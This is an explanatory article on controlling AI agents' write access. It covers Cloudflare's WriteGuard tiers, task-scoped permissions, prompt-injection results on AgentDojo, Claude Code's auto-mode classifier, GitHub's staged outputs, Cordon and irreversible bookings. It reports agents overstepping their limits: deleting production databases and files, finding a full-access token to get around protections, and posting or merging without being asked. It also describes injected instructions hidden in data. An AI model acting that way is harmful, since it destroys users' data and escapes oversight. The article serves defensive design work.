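Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, drew a similar conclusion after Claude Code deleted the site's production database earlier in the year while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. According to Chandler, Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily tests that restore them, and protection against deletion, but none of these measures changed the agent itself. They would also limit the damage from a careless employee or a faulty script.

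### One cable and several routes

A write-blocker only has to cover one cable, but PocketOS's data could be reached by several routes, each protected differently on the day of the deletion.

| Route to the production data | Main limit on a deletion |
|---|---|
| SQL queries to the database | The permissions of the database account |
| Railway's dashboard | A 48-hour delay |
| Railway's command-line program | A delay, according to Bedell |
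| Railway's MCP server | A fixed set of tools and the projects the user had selected |
| Railway's API, with the stored token | None, because the token had full access |

The agent used the last of these. It may not have been trying to avoid the others, since a search for any working token would have led it to the same one. Abdelwahab says that the agent "skipped past" protections that Railway had already built. Railway now encourages customers to use its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and doesn't need one stored on the user's disk. It claims that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only of what the agent does through the MCP server. If the agent also has a shell and can find an old token in a file, it can still call the API directly.

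An agent can find a route to live folders even within a single computer. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'*. It had followed Windows links from a testing environment into live folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

Removing credentials limits what an agent can access. Codex's cloud version provides the secrets a developer has configured while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. This is sensible, but it wouldn't remove a token that someone had pasted into a project file. An operator would have to search for such tokens separately, much as the agent did at PocketOS, and find out what each one can do.

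The operator may still miss a route for deleting a volume, so it is safer to put the control at Railway, which handles them all. Railway can apply the same delay whether the request comes from the dashboard, an MCP tool or a forgotten token. This delay is closer to a write-blocker than a setting in the code editor is, because it protects the data from every program that might try to delete it. Only Railway could build it, since PocketOS could choose a narrower token or keep its own backups but couldn't change how the API carried out a deletion.

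## Deciding which writes an agent may make

Most of an agent's writes are far smaller than deleting a database volume, and a company can't delay each one for 48 hours. If it wants an agent to answer customers or update tickets, it has to decide which writes to allow. It can sort them by the tool that makes them or by the task the user has set.

### The move from reading to writing

The largest study of agents' tools so far suggests that the people who install them increasingly want agents to write. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into three kinds:

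- Perception tools read data, for example by searching the internet or an internal database.
- Reasoning tools analyse data or plan, as a calculator or a simulation does.
- Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

Human experts who checked samples of the results agreed with the model on 81% of tools.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of published tools were action tools, so the rise reflects what people installed more than what developers wrote.

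Stein measured use by downloads, with figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. But someone who installs a browser tool may only let the agent read pages with it. The figures also leave out servers that run online and need no download, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The direction of the change is probably right, but 65% is not the share of agents' tool calls that write.

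Cloudflare has seen the same change among its own staff. In August 2026 its internal portal connected agents to 27 MCP servers, up from 13 in April, and Cloudflare reports that all of them began as read-only.

Applications that run agents often let the model choose which writes to make. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 such applications on GitHub. They found that 90.8% keep some kind of log and 77.2% let someone turn servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% require a person's approval before a tool call. In the rest, the model can call any tool that is turned on.

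### Four tiers of tools

Cloudflare built WriteGuard before it gave its agents more write access. WriteGuard sorts writes by tool and checks each call before the tool's own code runs. For every tool, an administrator chooses a risk tier, turns the tool on or off, and specifies where a label should go.

| Tier | Cloudflare's examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues; read a proposed code change |
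| Minimal impact | Add a reaction; mark a notification as read |
| Contained write | Add a comment; update a field in an issue |
| Critical | Merge code; start a production deployment; delete records in bulk |

According to Cloudflare's *Give agents write access. Keep control*, write tools stay off until someone allows them. WriteGuard is therefore an allow-list, so a write tool that a supplier adds later will not become available to every agent by accident.

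Cloudflare put these controls on the server because users can disable the ones in their own applications. NIST dropped the optional off switch from its write-blocker specification for a similar reason. The server is also the last place to block a call before the tool runs, as Cloudflare points out in another post.

Cloudflare illustrates WriteGuard with a merge request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to a project's shared code:

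1. **Reading.** An engineer asks an agent to summarize the proposed change. The agent calls `get_merge_request`, a read-only tool, and WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged.
2. **Commenting.** The engineer asks for comments on the change, and the agent calls `create_mr_note`, a contained write. WriteGuard adds a label showing that an agent wrote the comment on the engineer's behalf. It then lets the tool run and sends a record to the audit log.
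3. **Merging.** The agent tries to be helpful and calls `merge_mr`, although nobody asked it to. Merging usually starts a deployment at Cloudflare, so the company has put this tool in the critical tier and turned it off. WriteGuard blocks the call and records the attempt.

Cloudflare's agents work with their users' permissions, so without the label the code-hosting system would show only the engineer's name. The log lists the user, tool, tier and outcome of each call, among other details, and leaves out values treated as secret. Like a forensic examiner's audit trail, it lets someone else reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't include the reason for the write.

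### What the tiers miss

Cloudflare explains the need for WriteGuard with a story about an imaginary engineer called Joe. One of Joe's background agents has a cleanup instruction that is slightly too broad, and the agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon while Joe is closing others by hand. The ticketing system records every change under Joe's name, so nobody can easily tell which tickets to reopen.

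Labels and a log would make that repair much easier, but the tiers alone might not have prevented the damage. Closing a ticket updates one of its fields, which is a contained write, while deleting records in bulk is critical. But a thousand separate closures can do as much harm as one bulk operation, and WriteGuard assigns tiers to tools, not to the total effect of their calls. A limit on calls per hour would probably have caught Joe's agent. Cloudflare lists rate limits among the checks a server can make before running a tool.

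A rate limit won't stop a single bad comment. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the proposed code, and the agent obeys it by posting that the change is safe to merge. The agent uses `create_mr_note`, as it would for an honest review. WriteGuard labels the comment, logs it and lets it through. An administrator could turn off `create_mr_note`, but that would also stop the comments the engineer wanted.

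Cloudflare's sample configuration puts the tool for sending email in the contained-write tier and enables it. That tier would include both an email that confirms a meeting and one that sends a customer list to a stranger.

An agent's unwanted post has already caused a security incident at Meta. The Information reported in March 2026 that an engineer there had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent did so, then posted an answer without approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and a spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data.

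The agent had only written a forum reply, much like the comments that Cloudflare allows. The reply caused damage because a person trusted it. A label might have made the second employee more careful, but it would not have stopped the agent from posting the reply.

### Permission for one task

The Meta engineer had asked for an analysis, not a reply, so a control based on the request could have blocked the post. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues for this approach, in which an agent's permissions last for the current task instead of a whole session and nothing the agent reads along the way can widen them.

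The table applies the idea to Cloudflare's merge request. The two columns on the right assume a control that allows only the tools needed for the user's request.

| Tool call | WriteGuard, as Cloudflare configures it | If the user asked for a summary | If the user asked for review comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the merge request | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Add a comment | Allows, labels and logs | Blocks | Allows |
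| Merge the code | Blocks and logs | Blocks | Blocks |

Sorting writes by task makes a difference in the second row, where an agent that was only asked for a summary can't comment at all. Once the user has asked for comments, the sorting no longer helps, because the agent can post false comments as well as true ones.

The advantage of sorting by tool is that an administrator can forbid merging no matter what the user requests. A control based on the request alone would allow a merge if an engineer asked for one. A company could use both, limiting the agent to permitted tools and, within those, to what the user requested.

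### Turning a request into a plan

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a control of this kind. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the user's request into a plan. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's tool calls against that plan.

The planning model receives the request, the agent's standing instructions and a list of all available tools. It receives no tool output, so an attacker's text in an email or a web page cannot add a step to the plan. Each step has a list of permitted tools and may limit their inputs, for example to a recipient named in the request. Some steps have to wait for others.

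A call passes the main checks if the plan has a step for which all of these hold:

- The agent has completed every step that must come first.
- The tool is on that step's list.
- The inputs satisfy that step's limits.

The code blocks a call if the plan doesn't include its tool or if the call comes too early. If only the inputs are wrong, it flags the call for review. Checking a call takes about six microseconds because the code doesn't run a model.

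In one example, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes an attacker's instruction to send an email. The agent opens the event and tries to send the email. The code blocks the call because the plan has no step for sending email, but it allows both lookups the user needed.

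### What AgentDojo tests

Shavit took the test cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, across four simulated settings. It also describes goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with goals gives 629 test cases, each with the attacker's instructions placed in something the agent will read. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved. The attacker's text might fool a second model if one did the checking instead.

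Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple tool filter as one defence. The model picks the tools it needs for the task before it reads any outside data, and it can't use the others. With the filter, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases. It works well because many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacker usually needs the agent to write. In effect, the filter makes the agent read-only for just those tasks.

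The filter fails if the task and the attack need the same tools, as they do in 17% of the test cases. An agent that is supposed to pay a bill must be able to send money, and that may be all an attacker needs. The filter also fails if the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need because the result of one step determines the next.

### Local reads, external reads and writes

Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand, using their descriptions:

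| Kind of tool | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Local read | 44 | Looks up the user's own data, such as emails, files or bank records, and sends nothing out |
| External read | 1 | Opens a web page, so the address can carry data out |
| Write | 24 | Changes something or acts on the outside world |

Some versions of the control allow all local reads without checking them against the plan. An attacker may get the agent to search the user's mailbox, but this does no harm unless the agent then sends the results somewhere, which the code still checks. The web-page tool isn't exempt. When Shavit exempted it too, the attack success rate for the strictest plan rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

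### Security against interrupted work

For the main results, Shavit replayed published logs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, instead of running a new agent, and worked out which calls the code would have stopped. Attacks had succeeded in 45.7% of the logged cases for the 76 tasks in the final test. With the full set of checks, the rate fell to 3.3%. But the checks also flagged or blocked at least one call in 40% of the tasks that contained no attack.

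For the 3.3% figure, an attack counts as stopped only if the code would have caught the attacker's first call. That is a poor way to judge a version that deliberately lets harmless searches through, so Shavit also measured whether the code would have caught the first harmful step. Shavit added this second measure after seeing the effect of exempting local reads, but reports both. The table uses the second measure throughout.

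| Version | Attacks that succeed | Attack-free tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Attack-free tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 45.7% | None | None |
| List of permitted tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| All checks | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| All checks, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| Tools and inputs only, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

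The list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. Checking the order of the steps helps a little, but it interrupts much ordinary work because an agent may do the right things in a different order from the plan. The last version drops that check. It blocks a call in only 8.8% of ordinary tasks, but attacks succeed somewhat more often. A person or another program still has to deal with the calls it flags.

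Many of the remaining interruptions happen because the plan leaves out a tool the agent needs. The average plan permits about four of the 11 to 28 tools in each setting, and at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed one that the planning model had omitted. A write-blocker's designers can list harmless commands once and reuse the list for every disk, but the planning model has to write a new allow-list for every request, before anyone knows what the agent will find.

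Shavit gave the flagged and blocked calls to a second model, which could allow a call if the task seemed to need it. This model received the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the text that the tools had returned. The version in the table's last row was a useful improvement, though it approved only 7 of the 28 harmless calls. It approved none of the 226 harmful calls and took a few seconds per call.

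AgentDojo's simple tool filter does surprisingly well by comparison. On the same 76 tasks, Shavit calculated an attack success rate of 6.5% with the filter, and the agent completed 69.7% of attack-free tasks, compared with 67.1% with no defence. The filter's results come from live runs, where the agent could adapt to its shorter list of tools. The replay counts a task as lost if the code blocks a call, even though a live agent might have found another way to finish. Shavit therefore doesn't claim to have beaten the filter. For an operator choosing now, the filter is simpler, and there is better evidence that agents can still do ordinary work with it.

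### How far to trust the results

A replay can also make a control look safer than it is. Using one means assuming that an attack ends when the code blocks a call, but a live agent may look for another route, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credential failed. Shavit also did not test attacks written to get around the plan. Shavit works for Silverfort, a security company, which is a reason to want someone independent to repeat the test.

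The age of the model is a bigger problem. Shavit ran a small pilot without any defence on GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The attacker's text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it. Shavit did not test the control live because there was nothing for it to prevent.

Twenty runs are too few to show that newer agents are safe. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time, a pilot of that size would still find no successes about one time in eight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports big differences between models in a larger test, which Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review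 and 19.03% with full access. These results come from the maker of the better-scoring models, and the attacks were again fixed in advance. Still, they suggest that an operator can't assume every new model is free of the problem.

If prompt injection becomes rare, a control on writes will mainly deal with agents that misunderstand their users or do more than they were asked. Shavit's experiment provides little evidence about these cases, because every harmful call in it came from an attacker.

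### A request is not the same as an intention

A plan can show that a call fits the user's request, but not that the user wanted that call. With Joe's agent, the mistake was in the request. The agent would probably have passed Shavit's checks, because a plan for cleaning up tickets would include closing them, and by default the code lets an agent repeat a step any number of times.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes several ways a request can be a poor guide to what an agent may change. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may edit. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions unintentionally authorizes whatever an attacker writes there. Users also have limits in mind that they never mention, and even a better model can't recover these from the request because they aren't in it.

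A user who makes a clear request might also accept only some ways of carrying it out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It could process the records itself or send them to an outside service. Both would produce the report, but the second would disclose the records to another company. A step can therefore be relevant to a task without the user having authorized it.

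A match between the agent's calls and the plan also doesn't show that the right person made the request. Shavit simulated sessions in which an intruder took over the user's account. The code detected these sessions no better than chance, because the intruder's requests produced new plans and the agent's calls matched them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people have to stay involved. They found that none of 21 agent products on the market in April 2026 used a model to check actions against the user's intent, while 15 asked for approval of individual actions. They take this as evidence that human judgement works better, but the evidence is weak because companies may not have finished building model-based checks, and Claude Code's auto mode now does something very close to this.

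### Can a model judge what the user authorized?

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is supposed to decide whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The classifier should block this deletion because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

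In tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

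The set of 52 cases is small, and Anthropic has improved the classifier since, but the type of error is still informative. A write-blocker avoids this error because it blocks every write, regardless of what "clean up" covers.

Only the user knows what they meant, but asking them doesn't reliably settle the question because people approve nearly all such requests. Anthropic's newer figure for Claude Code, from August 2026, is a 97% approval rate. Anthropic also had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen at least 50 requests refused only about 5%.

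The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code and may have been less careful. The commands were also plainly dangerous, and a classifier's advantage could be much smaller for ambiguous requests, where the danger depends on what the user intended.

People seem to think harder about plans than about individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans because the proposed work is poor, not because it is unsafe. A user who reads a plan can notice that "clean up" includes the shared server before the agent deletes anything, and has to decide only once. Shavit's planning model could also show its plan to the user, and the code would then enforce a plan that a person had approved.

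## Letting an agent write to a copy first

An agent's actual changes may differ from its plan. Staging holds those changes in a copy or a queue for checking, so the agent can edit files and run programs that need to write while the original stays protected.

### How copy-on-write works

Copying a large project in full each time an agent starts would be slow. Copy-on-write avoids this by placing an empty layer over the original. When the agent reads a file, the system checks the layer first and reads the original only if the file isn't there. When the agent changes a file, the system saves the new version in the layer. Forensic devices that redirect writes do much the same with the sectors of a suspect's disk.

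Suppose a shop asks an agent to update the opening hours on its website, which consists of three files. The agent reads all three and edits one.

| File | Original | Layer | What the agent now reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contact.html` | The shop's address | Empty | The original |
| `hours.html` | "Open from 9" | "Open from 10" | The version in the layer |
| `prices.html` | The price list | Empty | The original |

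Visitors to the website still see "Open from 9". If the shop accepts the change, a program copies the new `hours.html` over the old one. If not, the program deletes the layer and the website stays as it was. If the agent had deleted `prices.html`, the layer would contain a marker that hides the file from the agent, but the file would remain in the original until the shop accepted the deletion.

If an employee edits `hours.html` while the agent is working, copying the agent's version over it would erase the employee's edit. The program therefore has to check that the original is still the version the agent started from.

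As with a redirecting device, an email to customers about the new hours would bypass the layer, so outgoing actions need a queue instead.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub uses such a queue in Agentic Workflows, a service that automatically runs coding agents for jobs such as sorting bug reports and updating documentation. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the service's general release to 28 October 2026.

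GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't. This is stricter than NIST's assumption that the user of a write-blocker will not try to bypass it. GitHub therefore keeps write credentials away from the agent. This would make it harder to repeat what happened at PocketOS, where an agent found a powerful token in a file.

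Suppose a developer sets up a workflow that investigates failed tests and reports bugs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it works in separate stages:

1. The agent reads the code and existing bug reports with read-only permissions.
2. It calls a tool to create a new report. The tool adds the request to a file, and nothing appears on GitHub yet.
3. After the agent finishes, a second job examines the requests and any code changes. This job uses another AI agent to look for leaked passwords, malicious code and similar problems. It has no permission to write and can only pass or fail the output.
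4. If the output passes, a third job creates the report, using permissions limited to that kind of write.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the third job to check the format of each of the agent's requests, enforce limits on the number of requests, and clean the text before contacting GitHub. If a request concerns another repository, the job must also check that the workflow's author has allowed it.

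GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the default limits for a single run, which include opening one issue (a bug report or task), closing one issue, and adding one comment, one pull request and three labels. The limit on closing issues would have stopped Joe's cleanup agent in Cloudflare's story, unless Joe had raised it.

In the specification's example, the tool reports success as soon as it has saved the request, although the issue doesn't exist yet. Like a write-blocker's false success, this could mislead an agent that tries to use the new issue. GitHub partly solves this with temporary IDs, which the agent can use to refer to the future issue in its other requests. The third job then replaces the temporary ID with the real number.

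Temporary IDs don't help if the agent needs to see the result of a write before deciding what to do next. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together* advises developers to move the next step into a second workflow, because the first makes its writes only at the end. A read-write agent could finish the job in one run.

GitHub also protects the computer the agent runs on. *Under the hood* describes mounting the computer's whole file system read-only and placing empty writable layers over selected folders. The agent can use the installed programs but can't change them. Unlike the layer in the website example, these layers hide the files beneath them, so they also limit what the agent can find. *Security Architecture* describes a somewhat looser arrangement in which the agent can write to the computer's home and temporary folders.

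The protection depends on how each author sets up the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protection doesn't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission, or custom jobs that an author adds. The threat-detection job is useful but relies on a model's judgement, so it may let something harmful through.

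Staging doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. Levi reports in *GitLost* that researchers got data out of private repositories through an Agentic Workflows agent. GitHub's October specification restricts sending private data to public places by default, but workflow authors can turn that restriction off unless they use the service's strict mode.

### Cordon: checking a whole task at once

GitHub's queue holds requests to GitHub. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a research system from June 2026 that stages a wider range of actions and checks them together at the end of a task. It intercepts each tool call and handles the effects in one of two ways:

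- It applies changes to local files, including deletions, to a shadow copy. The agent can see these changes, but nobody else can.
- It puts messages, web requests and other outward actions in an outbox.

Cordon also records how the agent's results depend on one another. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable by itself. When Cordon checks the whole task, it can trace the message back to a file containing a secret, even if the key no longer appears in the message.

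If the channel isn't authorized to receive that information, Cordon cancels the message and discards the changes to the files. If everything passes, it copies the changes to the real files and releases the message. Some actions also need a person's approval, which covers only that action.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks that would normally end in a harmful write or a leak. An ordinary agent caused the harm in all 45, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. They also built simplified versions of nine existing kinds of defence, such as sandboxes and output filters. Together these prevented 14 cases, missed 26 and detected the other five only after the damage.

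In one task, a cleanup command deleted many files. The command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to use, so a sandbox could let it run. Cordon collected the deletions first, found more than its policy allowed, and discarded them all.

The comparison favours Cordon, because the researchers designed the tasks around the risks it is meant to catch and used their own versions of the other defences. Every task was also risky, so a system that blocked everything would have had a perfect score too. Tests on selections from two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks give some evidence that Cordon doesn't block everything. On one, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of cases with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On the other, it succeeded in 100% of cases with or without Cordon.

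Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo a failed step. In 15 trials, it left no unwanted changes, and the agent could always continue its task. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup removed the extra files but failed in three trials because it didn't restore file permissions.

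The effect on task length depended mostly on approvals. The table gives averages for the 45 risky tasks, including time spent waiting for approval.

| Setting | Average time per task | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 seconds | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, all risky actions approved | 31.35 seconds | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, all risky actions rejected | 23.64 seconds | 1.42 million |
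| Cordon, some approved and some rejected | 31.12 seconds | 1.45 million |

Excluding the waiting time, tasks took 25% to 28% less time with Cordon than without it. Much of the saving came from stopping harmful tasks before the agent had finished them, so it doesn't show that staging speeds up ordinary work. Cordon's own work took 22% to 23% of the non-waiting time, which is probably a better guide to how much time it adds when nothing goes wrong.

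The prototype copies the agent's working folder before running a command, so larger projects take longer to prepare. A true copy-on-write layer would avoid most of that copying.

Cordon can stage only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. It either blocks unsupported tools or logs that they have crossed its boundary. It can't take back a message after releasing it from the outbox. If the system crashes while sending a message, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

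### A flight that outlives the trip

A layer of file changes is easy to discard because nobody else has seen it. Bookings are harder to undo, as Trofimov and Novikov show with an agent that has 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, the agent books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but they total 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros even though each tool did what the agent asked.

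Putting both bookings in an outbox would help only if the software running the agent could find out the prices before releasing the bookings. Even then, it would have to send them separately, so the airline might accept its booking and the hotel might then turn out to be full. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software above the tools can release several irreversible actions as a unit unless the tools take part.

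Three features would make the trip much safer to book:

- **A dry run or quote** reports what a booking would cost without making it. The agent would learn that the total was 100 euros over budget before paying anything.
- **A hold** reserves the seat or room for a limited time. The agent could hold both, check that they fit the budget, and then confirm them or let them expire.
- **A status query** reports whether an earlier request took effect. The agent would need this if the connection failed while it was booking.

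### Why payments and messages cannot be recalled

A refund is a second transaction that can also go wrong, and it doesn't erase the original payment. Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice, but the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. If the agent pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment worked, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may receive money for a payment that never happened, and if it abandons the task, the payment may still have gone through. It can avoid these mistakes by waiting, but then it never finishes the task.

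A status query would settle the matter, as would a payment identifier that lets the service recognize and ignore a repeated request. Databases usually recover from such uncertainty by having all participants follow a common procedure after a crash, but an outside service may not offer one.

Messages are hard to undo because people act on them. If a supplier receives an offer and starts work, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the work. The agent's software can prevent this only by holding the offer until it is final. In a negotiation this is impossible, because the agent has to send an offer to find out how the other side will respond.

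These cases come from a list of eight ways an agent's actions can leave the outside world in the wrong state. The table lists examples from Trofimov and Novikov, along with what a tool or service would have to offer to rule each one out.

| Failure | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | An identifier that makes repeated requests harmless |
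| Missing effect | The agent completes an order without the payment | A status query; for several actions, a way to commit them together |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that may not have happened | A status query, or a refund tool that checks first |
| Residue | A non-refundable flight remains after the trip is off | A reliable way to cancel, or staging |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before a manager rejects the hire | A dry run, a quote or a hold |
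| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room that the agent later gives up | A record of which actions depend on which |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file | A shared service that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent withdraws | Control over when outsiders see the offer |

Staging prevents many of these failures, but no system Trofimov and Novikov examined covers all eight, and none controls how outsiders react. They judge that Cordon handles residue and partly handles duplicated effects, orphaned compensation and premature effects.

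Agents also have no standard way to find out which of these features a tool offers. MCP's annotations can mark a call as safe to repeat, but they provide no identifier for the call and can't indicate a hold, a dry run or a method of cancelling. A tool's author can describe these features elsewhere, but an agent's developer then has to handle each tool separately. A November 2025 revision of MCP added experimental tasks, which let an agent's software check the progress of a long operation. The software needs a reference from the server to do this, and the connection may fail before the reference arrives.

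### Choosing what to apply

Staging lets a reviewer judge the exact changes, not just a description of them. In the website example, the shop can see that the agent changed its opening time from 9 to 10, but it needs to know the correct time to tell whether the change is right.

GitHub gives workflow authors several ways to involve a person. A preview mode shows what the agent would have done without making the changes. Rojas reports that authors can also require a reviewer before any job with write permission runs. For code, the agent can submit a pull request, which a person reviews before merging. ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*, which covers an early version from February 2026, reports that pull requests from agents always needed a person's approval.

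These reviews can become the main work. May Walter of Hud.io, a customer quoted in GitHub's (2026) June announcement, says that getting an agent to open a pull request is easy but trusting it enough to merge is hard. GitHub's specification describes a similar problem, in which an agent's output can look legitimate and stay within every limit but be wrong for the situation. Automatic checks can catch a leaked password or an eleventh comment when the limit is ten, but they are less likely to catch bad advice in a polite, well-written comment.

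A reviewer also has to decide whether to accept changes separately or together. GitHub's third job can reject one faulty request and still carry out the others, while Cordon commits or abandons a task as a whole. Separate decisions work well for unrelated bug reports but poorly for a trip, where the reviewer might accept the flight and reject the hotel.
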